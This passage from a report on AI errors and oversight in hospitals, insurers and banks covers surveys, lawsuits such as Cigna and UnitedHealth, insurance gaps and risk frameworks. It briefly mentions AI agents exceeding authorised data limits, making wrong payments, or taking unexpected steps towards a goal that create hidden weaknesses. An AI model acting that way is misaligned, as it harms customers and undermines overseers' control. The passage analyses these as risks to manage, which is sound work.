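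In the most recent of these surveys, published in 2025, 84% of 93 health insurers in 16 states used AI. About 92% had governance principles for it, but nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias. Even regular bias testing wouldn't measure how often an insurer's software wrongly recommends refusing treatment.

### US hospitals

The American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey is the main national source for hospitals. More than 2,000 take part, roughly half of those eligible. Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. Of these hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. So about a quarter of all hospitals used predictive models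 without reporting a local accuracy check.

The uneven results of Epic's first sepsis alarm showed that local checks matter. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 79% got them from the company that supplied their record system, so many were using the same products on quite different patients.

In the 2024 round, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to the federal health technology office ONC. Among those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after launch. Some of the improvement may come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that had checked only some of their models. The 79% figure also combines very different levels of effort, since a single review six months after launch would count the same as a weekly audit.

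About two thirds of these hospitals assigned evaluation to a committee or task force, and most named more than one group as responsible. A committee can decide what to test and when to switch a model off, but someone still has to collect the data and compare predictions with patient outcomes.

Local checks cost money, and Nong and colleagues found that they were more common in hospitals with high operating margins, in members of larger health systems and in hospitals that built their own models. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Poorer hospitals therefore have fewer models, but those that buy one are less likely to find out when it goes wrong. They will also lose a partial substitute for their own tests when record vendors' disclosure duties end in December 2026.

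There is much less evidence about generative tools. Nearly a third of hospitals in the 2024 round used generative AI built into their record system, but the questions about accuracy and bias concerned predictive models. The 82% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many hospitals check their AI scribes.

### Why the answers may be too favourable

All of these surveys rely on self-reporting, which can overstate how many organisations have these controls even when respondents answer honestly. A risk manager may count a control that is written into policy but not used, or one that covers only three of forty systems.

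Firms also have a reason to look compliant. The Bank of England published only anonymous totals in 2024, but it thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their support, so a bank might well assume that its own supervisor would see its answers. Hospitals have less to fear from the hospital association, though few would want to admit that they never checked a tool used on patients.

The person answering a survey often doesn't run the AI system. The hospital association asks for whoever knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. That person may know that a sepsis model passed a test before launch but not that nurses have stopped responding to its alerts. The answers can also understate the controls in place, for instance if a cardiology team audits its own software and never tells the chief information officer.

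Simple arithmetic shows how much exaggeration could matter. Suppose every organisation that has a control reports it, and a share *f* of those without it report it too. If *r* is the reported share, the true share is

(*r* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

| Reported share | True share if *f* is 10% | If *f* is 30% | If *f* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (AI policy, UK finance) | 93% | 91% | 88% |
| 79% (checks after launch, US hospitals) | 77% | 70% | 58% |
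| 50% (ongoing monitoring, UK finance) | 44% | 29% | 0% |

Nobody has measured *f*, so these are illustrations rather than corrections. Exaggeration barely affects the figure for policies but could account for all of the figure for monitoring. Firms can also exaggerate monitoring more easily, because almost any occasional check can pass for it, while a policy is a document they either have or don't. The real gap between the two is probably wider than the reported one.

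Independent auditors could estimate *f* by checking a random sample of respondents. For example, they could visit 50 firms that reported ongoing monitoring and ask each for its latest results. If ten had none, about a fifth of the positive answers would be wrong.

### What supervisors ask instead

Supervisors can ask for proof, and their findings so far are less reassuring. A week before the British survey results, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn partly from its supervisory work. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, cites a press alert that summarises the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings that the FCA has detected failings at more than 200 companies.

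This doesn't contradict the 94%, since a firm can have a policy and still monitor badly. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the 200 companies without knowing how many the FCA looked at and what it counted as a failing. Firms should still expect to have to support their survey answers. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), expects more scrutiny and advises firms to have evidence ready.

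Supervisors may also be losing interest in human review, one of the easiest controls to report. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, think it matters more that firms keep overall accountability. That makes sense given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. But most British firms already had an accountable person in 2024, and naming one doesn't reduce errors unless that person demands figures on them.

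US examiners have begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources quoted by Reuters in June, reports detailed questions from the OCC and the Federal Reserve about controls, governance, client data and plans for when AI fails. Examiners particularly want to know whether a system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards. The questions are reportedly meant only to help regulators understand how banks use AI. Regulators had told the Government Accountability Office by May 2025 that they were already carrying out examinations focused on AI.

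British firms said they relied on sellers' assurances, and the vendor questions address that weakness. An examiner can ask to see the vendor's test results or have the bank show that it can switch a system off, whereas a survey would only record a "yes". But the reported questions are mostly about security and keeping the bank running. None covers how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors staff catch. The OCC's November framework does cover performance monitoring, so an examiner could now ask a bank how many credit memos it audited last month, how many contained errors and how many of those an officer had already signed.

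## Case reports: incidents, lawsuits and enforcement

Lawsuits and official investigations can force a firm to hand over records that it could withhold from a survey. The best-documented cases in healthcare and lending include two settlements and two ongoing lawsuits. No court has found in any of them that the system made a particular error, so much of the public record consists of allegations and denials.

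### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries and notes inside a hospital's record system. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 and told hospitals that the software drafted notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

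In September 2024 the Texas attorney general called Pieces's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports. Under the settlement, the company paid nothing but must make clear disclosures about such figures (Holland & Knight, 2024). The state's case was about advertising rather than any particular wrong note, and the settlement did not establish the true error rate.

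By the 3/*n* rule, Pieces would have had to check 300,000 notes without finding a severe hallucination to prove its advertised rate of severe hallucinations. At the UC Davis median of 38 seconds per draft, this would take more than 3,000 hours. The company had enough notes for such a test. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. Even at the advertised rate, those could contain up to 54 severe hallucinations.

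UC Davis physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of another product's drafts, about 5,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The UC Davis figure includes omissions, and UC Davis and Pieces may define a serious error differently, so the gap doesn't show that Pieces was wrong. But a hospital can't interpret an error rate until it knows what the vendor counts as severe and who checked for errors.

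The doctor who signs a note is supposed to catch any hallucinations in it, but a very low advertised hallucination rate can weaken that check. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day and believes the advertised rate would expect one severe hallucination in about 20 years of work, and so would have little reason to read each draft closely.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx process compares the procedure on a medical bill with the patient's diagnosis codes. If Cigna's coverage policy doesn't list the diagnosis as a reason for the procedure, the claim goes to a medical director. This doctor can sign off on a denial, and the sign-off is the control against wrong denials.

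Customers sued the health insurer Cigna in California in July 2023, relying on an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. They allege that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That would total about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending one minute on each request would have taken about 5,000 hours, the equivalent of about 14 doctors working full time for the two months.

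Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna states that directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case against Cigna proceed in March 2025. At that stage a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The customers' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director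 pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the software. The ruling sets no minimum time, so it is unclear whether 30 seconds would be enough.

The case also shows how hard it is for patients to know what went wrong with their insurance claims. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. The judge dismissed those three plaintiffs' legal claims about PxDx. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, received a denial letter that mentioned PxDx, but says he learned of Cigna's practice only from ProPublica's article, about five years after the denial.

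The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage. The remaining dispute is therefore about how Cigna made its decisions, not whether each decision was wrong.

Even a director who took several minutes might miss some errors, because the director has much the same information as the software. If a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code, the director will find the same mismatch between diagnosis and procedure that the software flagged. Cigna says its directors overturn denials on appeal when they receive evidence that the patient needed the care. They could then catch a coding error that was missed at sign-off, but only if the patient appeals.

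Two of the original plaintiffs remain, after a third left the case in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court will next decide whether they can represent everyone whose claims PxDx handled. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that written arguments on that question run until March 2027. The court had already set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

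### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates what care patients will need after they leave hospital. In a 2023 lawsuit, members of its Medicare Advantage plans allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to refuse further care in nursing facilities.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a review process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. When they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they pass the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's information and decides. This fits the Medicare rule that a suitable health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity. The parties dispute whether the doctors made the decisions themselves or just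 followed the AI system's prediction, and the court has left that question for later.

A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and its nH Predict tool in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much the software contributed, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. It also doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, which an independent review of a random sample of cases could estimate.

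The lawsuit may produce better evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool and how UnitedHealth evaluated and paid the staff who made recommendations. It can withhold the source code and underlying data.

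The staff records may be more useful than the code. For example, if a company rewarded employees for ending care on the predicted date, a doctor's signature would be weak evidence of independent judgement, even if the prediction was good.

In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of the plaintiffs' loss is how much they overpaid for their plans. On that theory, members might recover money even if a refusal was medically correct, because they paid for a doctor's decision and did not get one.

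### Earnest's loan models

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, has used AI models since 2014. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process with "knockout rules" that rejected some applicants early.

In July 2025 the student loan lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it did too little to stop its models from disadvantaging non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement took the place of a court order, so no court tested the allegations.

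The state also alleged, according to National Law Review, that the models and the process for overriding them lacked proper oversight, and that Earnest failed to check for discriminatory effects. If nobody monitors overrides, staff can use them to help some groups of applicants more than others, even though a lender might cite those overrides as proof of human review.

Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal this kind of error. Suppose a lender marks down applicants from colleges whose former students often default, and 40% of one ethnic group attended such colleges but only 10% of another. The rule affects the first group four times as often without using anyone's ethnicity. It may also improve the model's predictions, so a validation team that measured only accuracy would approve it. If a knockout rule rejects applicants at the first stage, later checks can't help them.

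According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), Earnest must now maintain a detailed governance structure and report regularly on its compliance.

### Customers' own agents in bank accounts

Detailed public accounts of a bank's own AI agent causing a loss are hard to find. The closest case involves agents that customers use to manage their money. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected such agents working in customers' accounts.

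Passwords and fraud checks are poorly suited to catching an AI agent's mistakes because banks use them mainly to keep out strangers. If a customer asks an agent to pay a $300 bill and it pays $3,000, the login check won't stop the payment, because the agent has the right password and is acting for the right person. A bank could catch more of these errors by asking the customer to confirm unusual amounts, as long as the agent can't answer for the customer.

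Major US banks have warned that customers could be financially responsible for mistakes made by AI (Michelle, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026). California is examining whether the banks' terms unfairly shift losses caused by AI agents to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

The customer chose the agent, so it seems reasonable for them to bear some of the risk. But a bank that can pass the whole loss on to the customer has less reason to build a safeguard, even if it could prevent the loss more cheaply than anyone else.

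### Missing, nominal and misdirected controls

The table shows how each control may have failed, if the critics are right, and what evidence could settle the question.

| Case | Control | Possible failure | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Hospitals' own tests before buying | Missing, if hospitals relied on the advertised rate | An independent audit of randomly chosen notes |
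| Cigna | Sign-off by a medical director | Nominal | Time spent on each claim, and what the director opened |
| UnitedHealth | A doctor's decision on each refusal | Nominal | How often doctors departed from the prediction |
| Earnest | Oversight of models and overrides | Missing a test for discrimination | Approval rates by group among similar applicants |
| Customers' agents | Passwords and fraud checks | Aimed at strangers, not mistaken agents | How many disputed payments an authorised agent made |

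A control that exists in name only is harder to detect than a missing one, because it appears in the firm's policies and the firm reports having it in surveys. The firm could detect the problem by timing reviewers and planting errors in the material they review to see whether they catch them.

A careful check doesn't help if it tests for the wrong error. A lender that responded to discrimination complaints by making its loan-default model more accurate could make the problem worse. In the European lending experiment, the more accurate model used gender and nationality.

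### Who bears the loss

A firm that buys a model from a vendor still has to keep its own promises to customers. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth acquired it in May 2020. The suit covers refusals from November 2019, so an outside company ran the tool for about the first six months of that period. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's own plan documents, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In a *Joint Status Report* (2025), UnitedHealth reserved the right to argue that the plaintiffs sued the wrong party.

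A firm that pays for a vendor's error may struggle to recover the money. *The AI Insurance Gap and What It Means for Technology Contracts*, an article by the law firm Honigman, warns that AI vendors arrange their business to avoid bearing these losses. A hospital could ask the vendor to write the advertised error rate into the contract, along with what counts as an error, how it is measured and what the vendor will pay if the product fails. If the vendor refuses, the hospital should trust the rate less.

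A human reviewer in name only may give a firm little legal protection. The Cigna ruling suggests that a reviewer's signature won't end a lawsuit early if customers plausibly allege that nobody reviewed the case. But that ruling depends on plan terms and a California law that reserve medical decisions for professionals. The UnitedHealth claims depend on a similar promise. An insurer could remove the promise from its documents wherever the law allows, which would reduce its legal risk without improving its decisions. In its action against Earnest, Massachusetts instead alleged harmful effects, which a lender couldn't avoid by changing its promises about human review.

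### What insurance may not cover

Insurance can spread the cost of errors, but many policies predate these systems. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Testudo. The report finds that standard policies do not cover hallucinations, biased algorithms and drift. Gallagher uses the term "silent AI" for risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes, which leaves the firm and its insurer to argue about coverage after a loss.

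Suppose an AI scribe has been recording wrong doses for a month. If a patient is injured and sues, the hospital's malpractice policy may well pay, whoever drafted the note. But the hospital may also have to recheck 20,000 notes, most of which harmed nobody, and a cyber policy may not cover that work if there was no attack. A bank could face a similar gap in coverage if drift in its credit-scoring model led it to reject hundreds of sound borrowers.

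Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Gallagher points out that so many firms rely on a few model providers that one fault could affect them all. An insurer can normally cover a thousand hospitals because they rarely suffer the same loss in the same month, but a bad update to a shared model could cause the same loss at many of them at once.

The Gallagher Re report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% from 2021 to 2025. The starting number was probably small, since a rise from 32 suits to 345, for example, would give that percentage. *Gallagher Re*, a summary on the insurance site Captive.com, gives a cumulative total of more than 700.

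These numbers are a poor guide to the risk from errors in banks and hospitals. They probably include many copyright disputes over training data, and they may leave out the Cigna, UnitedHealth and Earnest cases, which concern systems that sort, predict or score rather than write text. The Royal Gazette notes that Testudo provides AI liability insurance, so it benefits if firms decide they need more cover. The gap in cover still seems real, and a firm can check for it by asking its insurer in writing how each policy would treat specific errors.

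### Why visible failures dominate

Published cases over-represent errors that someone can see and sue over. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay gets a letter and perhaps a large bill. But if an AI scribe leaves a symptom out of a visit note, the patient may never find out, even if the omission delays a diagnosis by a year.

Suppose wrong refusals and harmful omissions are equally common, but one in 1,000 people affected by a refusal sues, compared with one in 100,000 affected by an omission. Courts would see 100 refusal cases for every omission case. Errors in the customer's favour, such as an insurer paying for a scan the patient didn't need, are even less likely to reach court because few patients sue over them.

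The rules for lawsuits also favour cases about large, uniform systems. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs are in federal court under a rule that requires a proposed class of more than 100 people and more than $5 million in dispute. A case against a clinic whose software harmed 60 patients would not qualify under that rule. Some errors also become visible only when many people's results are compared. A rejected Earnest applicant could not have shown from one letter that the lender refused some groups more often, so an attorney general with access to the company's records was better placed to bring the case.

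These cases can't be used to estimate how often the controls fail, because an error that a reviewer catches usually gives no one grounds to sue. A payer with one notorious lawsuit may have a better record than a competitor whose patients never learned how it made its decisions.

Errors in a bank's internal work are probably among the least visible. If a credit memo contains a wrong figure, the borrower may never see it, and the bank has little reason to publish the mistake even if it later loses money on the loan. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that bored staff will miss mistakes made by models that are usually right. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected step towards its assigned goal and create a weakness that staff struggle to spot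 at the time.

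## Do risk frameworks deal with what firms do not know?

A firm that follows a recognised risk framework has to list its AI systems, name who is responsible for them and write down the risks it knows about. It rarely has to state how sure it is of an error rate, or limit its use of a system when it is unsure. Some older rules for banks and medical software penalise firms for weak evidence, and AI frameworks could include similar rules.

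Suppose a hospital checks 300 of its AI scribe's notes, finds a serious error in three and reports an error rate of 1%. A framework that dealt well with epistemic uncertainty would make the hospital answer five more questions:

1. What is the range? With so few errors, any true rate from 0.2% to 2.9% is plausible (95% confidence interval).
2. How strong is the evidence? All 300 notes may come from one clinic.
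3. What will the hospital do about probabilities it can't estimate, such as the chance that a wrong note harms a patient?
4. What safety margin or limit on use makes up for what it doesn't know?
5. What new evidence would make it revise the assessment?

### The NIST and ISO frameworks

NIST, the US standards agency, released its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for public comment, the SI ("super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0. The draft keeps the original's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

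Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers ranges and evidence fairly well. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends testing with "associated measures of uncertainty". It also recommends that firms record the limits of a system's knowledge and how far its results hold outside the conditions in which it was developed. A hospital that followed this advice would report the range of 0.2% to 2.9% and mention that all the notes came from one clinic.

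The advice on what to do next is much vaguer. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out that a firm's inability to measure a risk doesn't make the risk either high or low. The firm still has to decide how to treat the risk, and NIST offers no default. It asks firms to document the risks they can't measure, and the generative AI profile repeats the request, as myctrl.tools' *Measure 1* shows. A hospital can therefore record that it does not know how often wrong notes harm patients and keep using the system.

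NIST also leaves each firm to decide how much risk to tolerate. Before release, the firm should show that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". If the hospital tolerates an error rate of 2%, its estimate of 1% is within the limit, but the top of its range, 2.9%, is above it. NIST doesn't say which figure the firm should use. It tells firms to stop using a system if severe harm is occurring, but a hospital that doesn't measure harm may not notice it.

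NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes draft guidance on combining technology risks, including AI, and expressing them in financial and other terms that executives can compare with ordinary business risks. This should help with budgets, but it could further hide what firms do not know. A $1 million loss a bank calculated from ten years of fraud records would look the same to executives as a $1 million loss a committee guessed, unless the bank also recorded the strength of the evidence.

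The 2018 edition of ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that safety standards usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO 31000 asks organisations to take account of the limits of their information, but Touzet and colleagues consider it less relevant to AI safety because it mainly concerns risks to the organisation itself. For example, a bank may meet all its own objectives even if it wrongly refuses a loan to a sound company.

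ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI, and outside auditors can certify firms against it. A firm has to assess the consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its realistic likelihood, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals. Managers have to sign off on any risk that remains. The standard sets no minimum accuracy or number of outputs to check, so a hospital could be certified whether its AI scribe makes serious errors in 1% of notes or 10%.

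### The EU AI Act and American bank guidance

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

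According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, software that judges whether a person is creditworthy counts as high-risk. A score for personal loans therefore falls under the duties for high-risk systems, but the credit memo assistant doesn't, because it assesses companies.

Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider (usually the developer) to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting thresholds beforehand is a strength because the provider can't change them after seeing the results. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and Article 9 doesn't require stricter ones when the test is small.

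The provider also need only look for risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable". Few people would have foreseen an AI scribe writing up a physical examination after a telephone call, as two commercial products did. The Act relies on monitoring after release to find such errors.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. A single figure would seem to satisfy this requirement. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the physicians in Pakistan followed wrong advice even after 20 hours of training on language models. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors these overseers catch.

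Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* advises firms to use the delay to set up testing and monitoring. A lender that started in August 2026 would have 16 months of data on its own errors by the time the duties begin.

American bank regulators go a little further in one situation. If a bank uses a model before validating it, they expect the bank to consider limits on its use. The Federal Reserve also mentions "overlays", which are adjustments to a model's output, for models that no longer perform as expected. But the 2026 guidance dropped the 2011 letter's advice to give managers a range of estimates. The OCC ranks AI systems mainly by consequence and autonomy, so an examiner can classify a system even if nobody knows its error rate. The nine factors it uses do not include the strength of the bank's evidence about errors.

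### Older rules that make firms pay for ignorance

Some EU banks have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb losses. These banks must add a *margin of conservatism* to their estimates. By law, the margin depends on the likely range of error, so it must be larger when the data or methods are worse.

Suppose 2% of a bank's past borrowers defaulted. If that figure comes from 1,000 loans, its standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. Adding 1.28 standard errors gives 2.6%, and the bank can be about 90% sure that the true rate is no higher. With 10,000 loans, the same method gives 2.2%. The 90% is only an example and isn't set by law. Because a higher estimated default rate generally means the bank must hold more capital, it has a financial reason to collect better data.

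A similar EU rule covers assets that have no reliable market price. Suppose reasonable models value a contract at anything from €9 million to €11 million, and the bank's accounts show €10 million. The bank has to find a price at which it is 90% confident it could sell. If that price is €9.3 million, it deducts the €0.7 million difference from its capital, less any allowance for diversification. If it can't work out a range, it has to set the deduction by expert judgement.

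Makers of medical software use a blunter method. Under the international standard IEC 62304, as amended in 2015, a maker classifying its software has to assume a 100% chance that it will fail. The class then depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, given the controls outside the software. The maker of an infusion pump can't get a lower class by arguing that its software almost never causes an overdose, but it may get one by adding a mechanical valve that limits the flow.

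A bank could likewise assume that an agent that emails borrowers will send a wrong message, and plan for what happens next. This assumption is less useful for an AI scribe, which makes errors every week. A hospital that produces 5,000 notes a week needs to know whether the scribe's error rate is 0.1% or 10%, and the assumption is the same in both cases.

The table compares the newer frameworks with these older rules.

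| Text | If nobody can estimate a probability | What weak evidence costs the firm |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Document the risk and track it | Nothing fixed; the firm sets its own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess the consequences | Nothing fixed; managers accept the remaining risk |
| EU AI Act | No specific instruction | Nothing fixed; the provider sets the thresholds |
| OCC framework | Rank the system by its consequences | Nothing fixed; the bank chooses its controls |
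| EU bank capital rules | Use the regulator's standard figures | More capital |
| EU valuation rules | Use expert judgement | A deduction from capital |
| Medical-software standard | Assume that the software fails | The maker needs controls outside the software |

The bank rules don't transfer directly to AI that writes text, because banks can't tell from repayment records how often credit memos are wrong. The extra capital protects the bank and its depositors but not a company that the bank wrongly turns away.

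### Proposals from risk scientists

Risk science, the study of how to assess and communicate risk in any field, has methods for expressing what an assessor doesn't know, but few people use them. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools. Only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much they might vary. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) reviewed about 370 publications and found that practical use of such methods remains limited in many fields.

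One method is to state a probability as a range. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an assessor puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. The assessor then rates the knowledge behind the range as strong, moderate or weak. A careful assessment that is rated weak because data are scarce can still be better than a confident one that hides its assumptions.

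The hospital's range of 0.2% to 2.9% allows only for chance. If its auditors may have missed up to half of the errors, the top of the range doubles to 5.8%. The hospital might rate its knowledge as moderate at best, because all the notes came from one clinic and the vendor may update the model.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear plants and spacecraft to trace each step from a failure to the harm it causes. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact probabilities with broad bands and records the assumptions behind them. It focuses mainly on catastrophic harm from general-purpose AI, but a hospital could use the same approach for the 260,000 notes its scribe writes in a year.

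| Step | Low | High | Strength of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | 0.2% | 5.8% | Moderate: one audit |
| Errors that the signing doctor misses | 50% | 67% | Moderate: experiments elsewhere |
| Missed errors that harm a patient | 0.1% | 10% | Weak: an invented guess |
| Patients harmed in a year | 0.3 | 1,000 | Weak |

The last row multiplies the 260,000 notes by the three percentages above it, which gives a range from about one patient every four years to 1,000 a year. Both ends are unlikely, since all three percentages would have to be at their lowest or highest together, but the hospital can't rule them out. Single best guesses of 1%, 50% and 1% would give 13 patients a year, which looks precise enough to act on but doesn't show this uncertainty.

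The hospital can also use the table to decide what to study. The guess about harm contributes a factor of 100 to the range, the error rate a factor of 29 and the doctors' performance a factor of only 1.3. The hospital would therefore gain most by finding out what happened after past errors. If it traced 300 errors that doctors had missed and none had harmed a patient, the 3/*n* rule would lower the high figure for harm from 10% to 1%, and the worst case would fall from 1,000 patients a year to about 100.

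The hospital could limit its use of the scribe so that the worst case does not exceed, say, 25 harmed patients a year. It could then use the scribe for about 120 notes a week at first, and for about 1,200 after tracing the 300 errors. If it had relied on the single estimate of 13 patients, it could have used the scribe for all 5,000 notes. This limit works much like the bank's margin of conservatism, because the hospital can use the scribe more as it learns more.

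But limited use slows learning. At 120 notes a week and an error rate of 1%, with doctors missing half the errors, the hospital would take almost ten years to collect 300 missed errors. To learn faster, it would have to pool cases with other hospitals or study errors in old notes that doctors wrote themselves.

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their method. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network doesn't divide neatly into parts. This objection matters less for the hospital, which can measure the scribe's overall error rate and then follow what people do with the notes.

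Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, an article on computer security, observes that organisations usually record whatever they don't understand as accepted risk. Dykstra proposes keeping a register of these remaining unknowns, naming who is responsible for each, and tracking assumptions so that people notice when one no longer holds. For example, an entry might state that nobody has tested the scribe in visits with an interpreter, and that the clinic's head has barred it from those visits until staff have checked 300 notes from such visits. This is more useful than a general warning that accuracy may vary, because staff know what to do.

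### Are the present frameworks adequate?

Banks can make many good decisions about controls without knowing the probability of an error. If an agent could make a $1 million payment that the bank can't reverse, the bank should probably require a person's approval whether the agent errs once in 100 payments or once in 10,000. A draft that an officer can correct needs less protection. A bank can rank systems by how much harm an error could do and whether the error can be reversed, then put controls in place now instead of waiting years for data.

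Flexible principles also last longer than fixed numbers. A regulator that set a maximum hallucination rate in 2023 would have based it on models that most firms have since replaced. Requiring firms to report numbers can also encourage misleading ones. NIST warns that firms can oversimplify or game their measurements, and a hospital that had to supply a range could invent one.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They argue that AI developers don't yet understand how their models work well enough to offer strong guarantees. But a bank can guarantee some things without understanding the model, for instance by giving an agent no way to make payments.

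The main weakness of the AI frameworks is that they don't specify how much evidence is enough. One hospital could check 30 notes and another 30,000, and if neither found an error, both could report that they had tested their scribe and documented the result. Yet by the 3/*n* rule, the second hospital's upper bound on its error rate would be a thousand times lower.

A regulator can set specific thresholds without making them permanent. Utah's pass marks for Legion's prescription pilot rest on small samples, but the company knows what it has to show before doctors reduce their checks, and the state can set different figures for its next pilot. The general frameworks help a firm decide which systems need the most control, but they do not adequately help it decide when it knows enough about a system to rely on it. They could let each firm choose the numbers but require it to state in advance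 how much evidence it needs for each increase in use.

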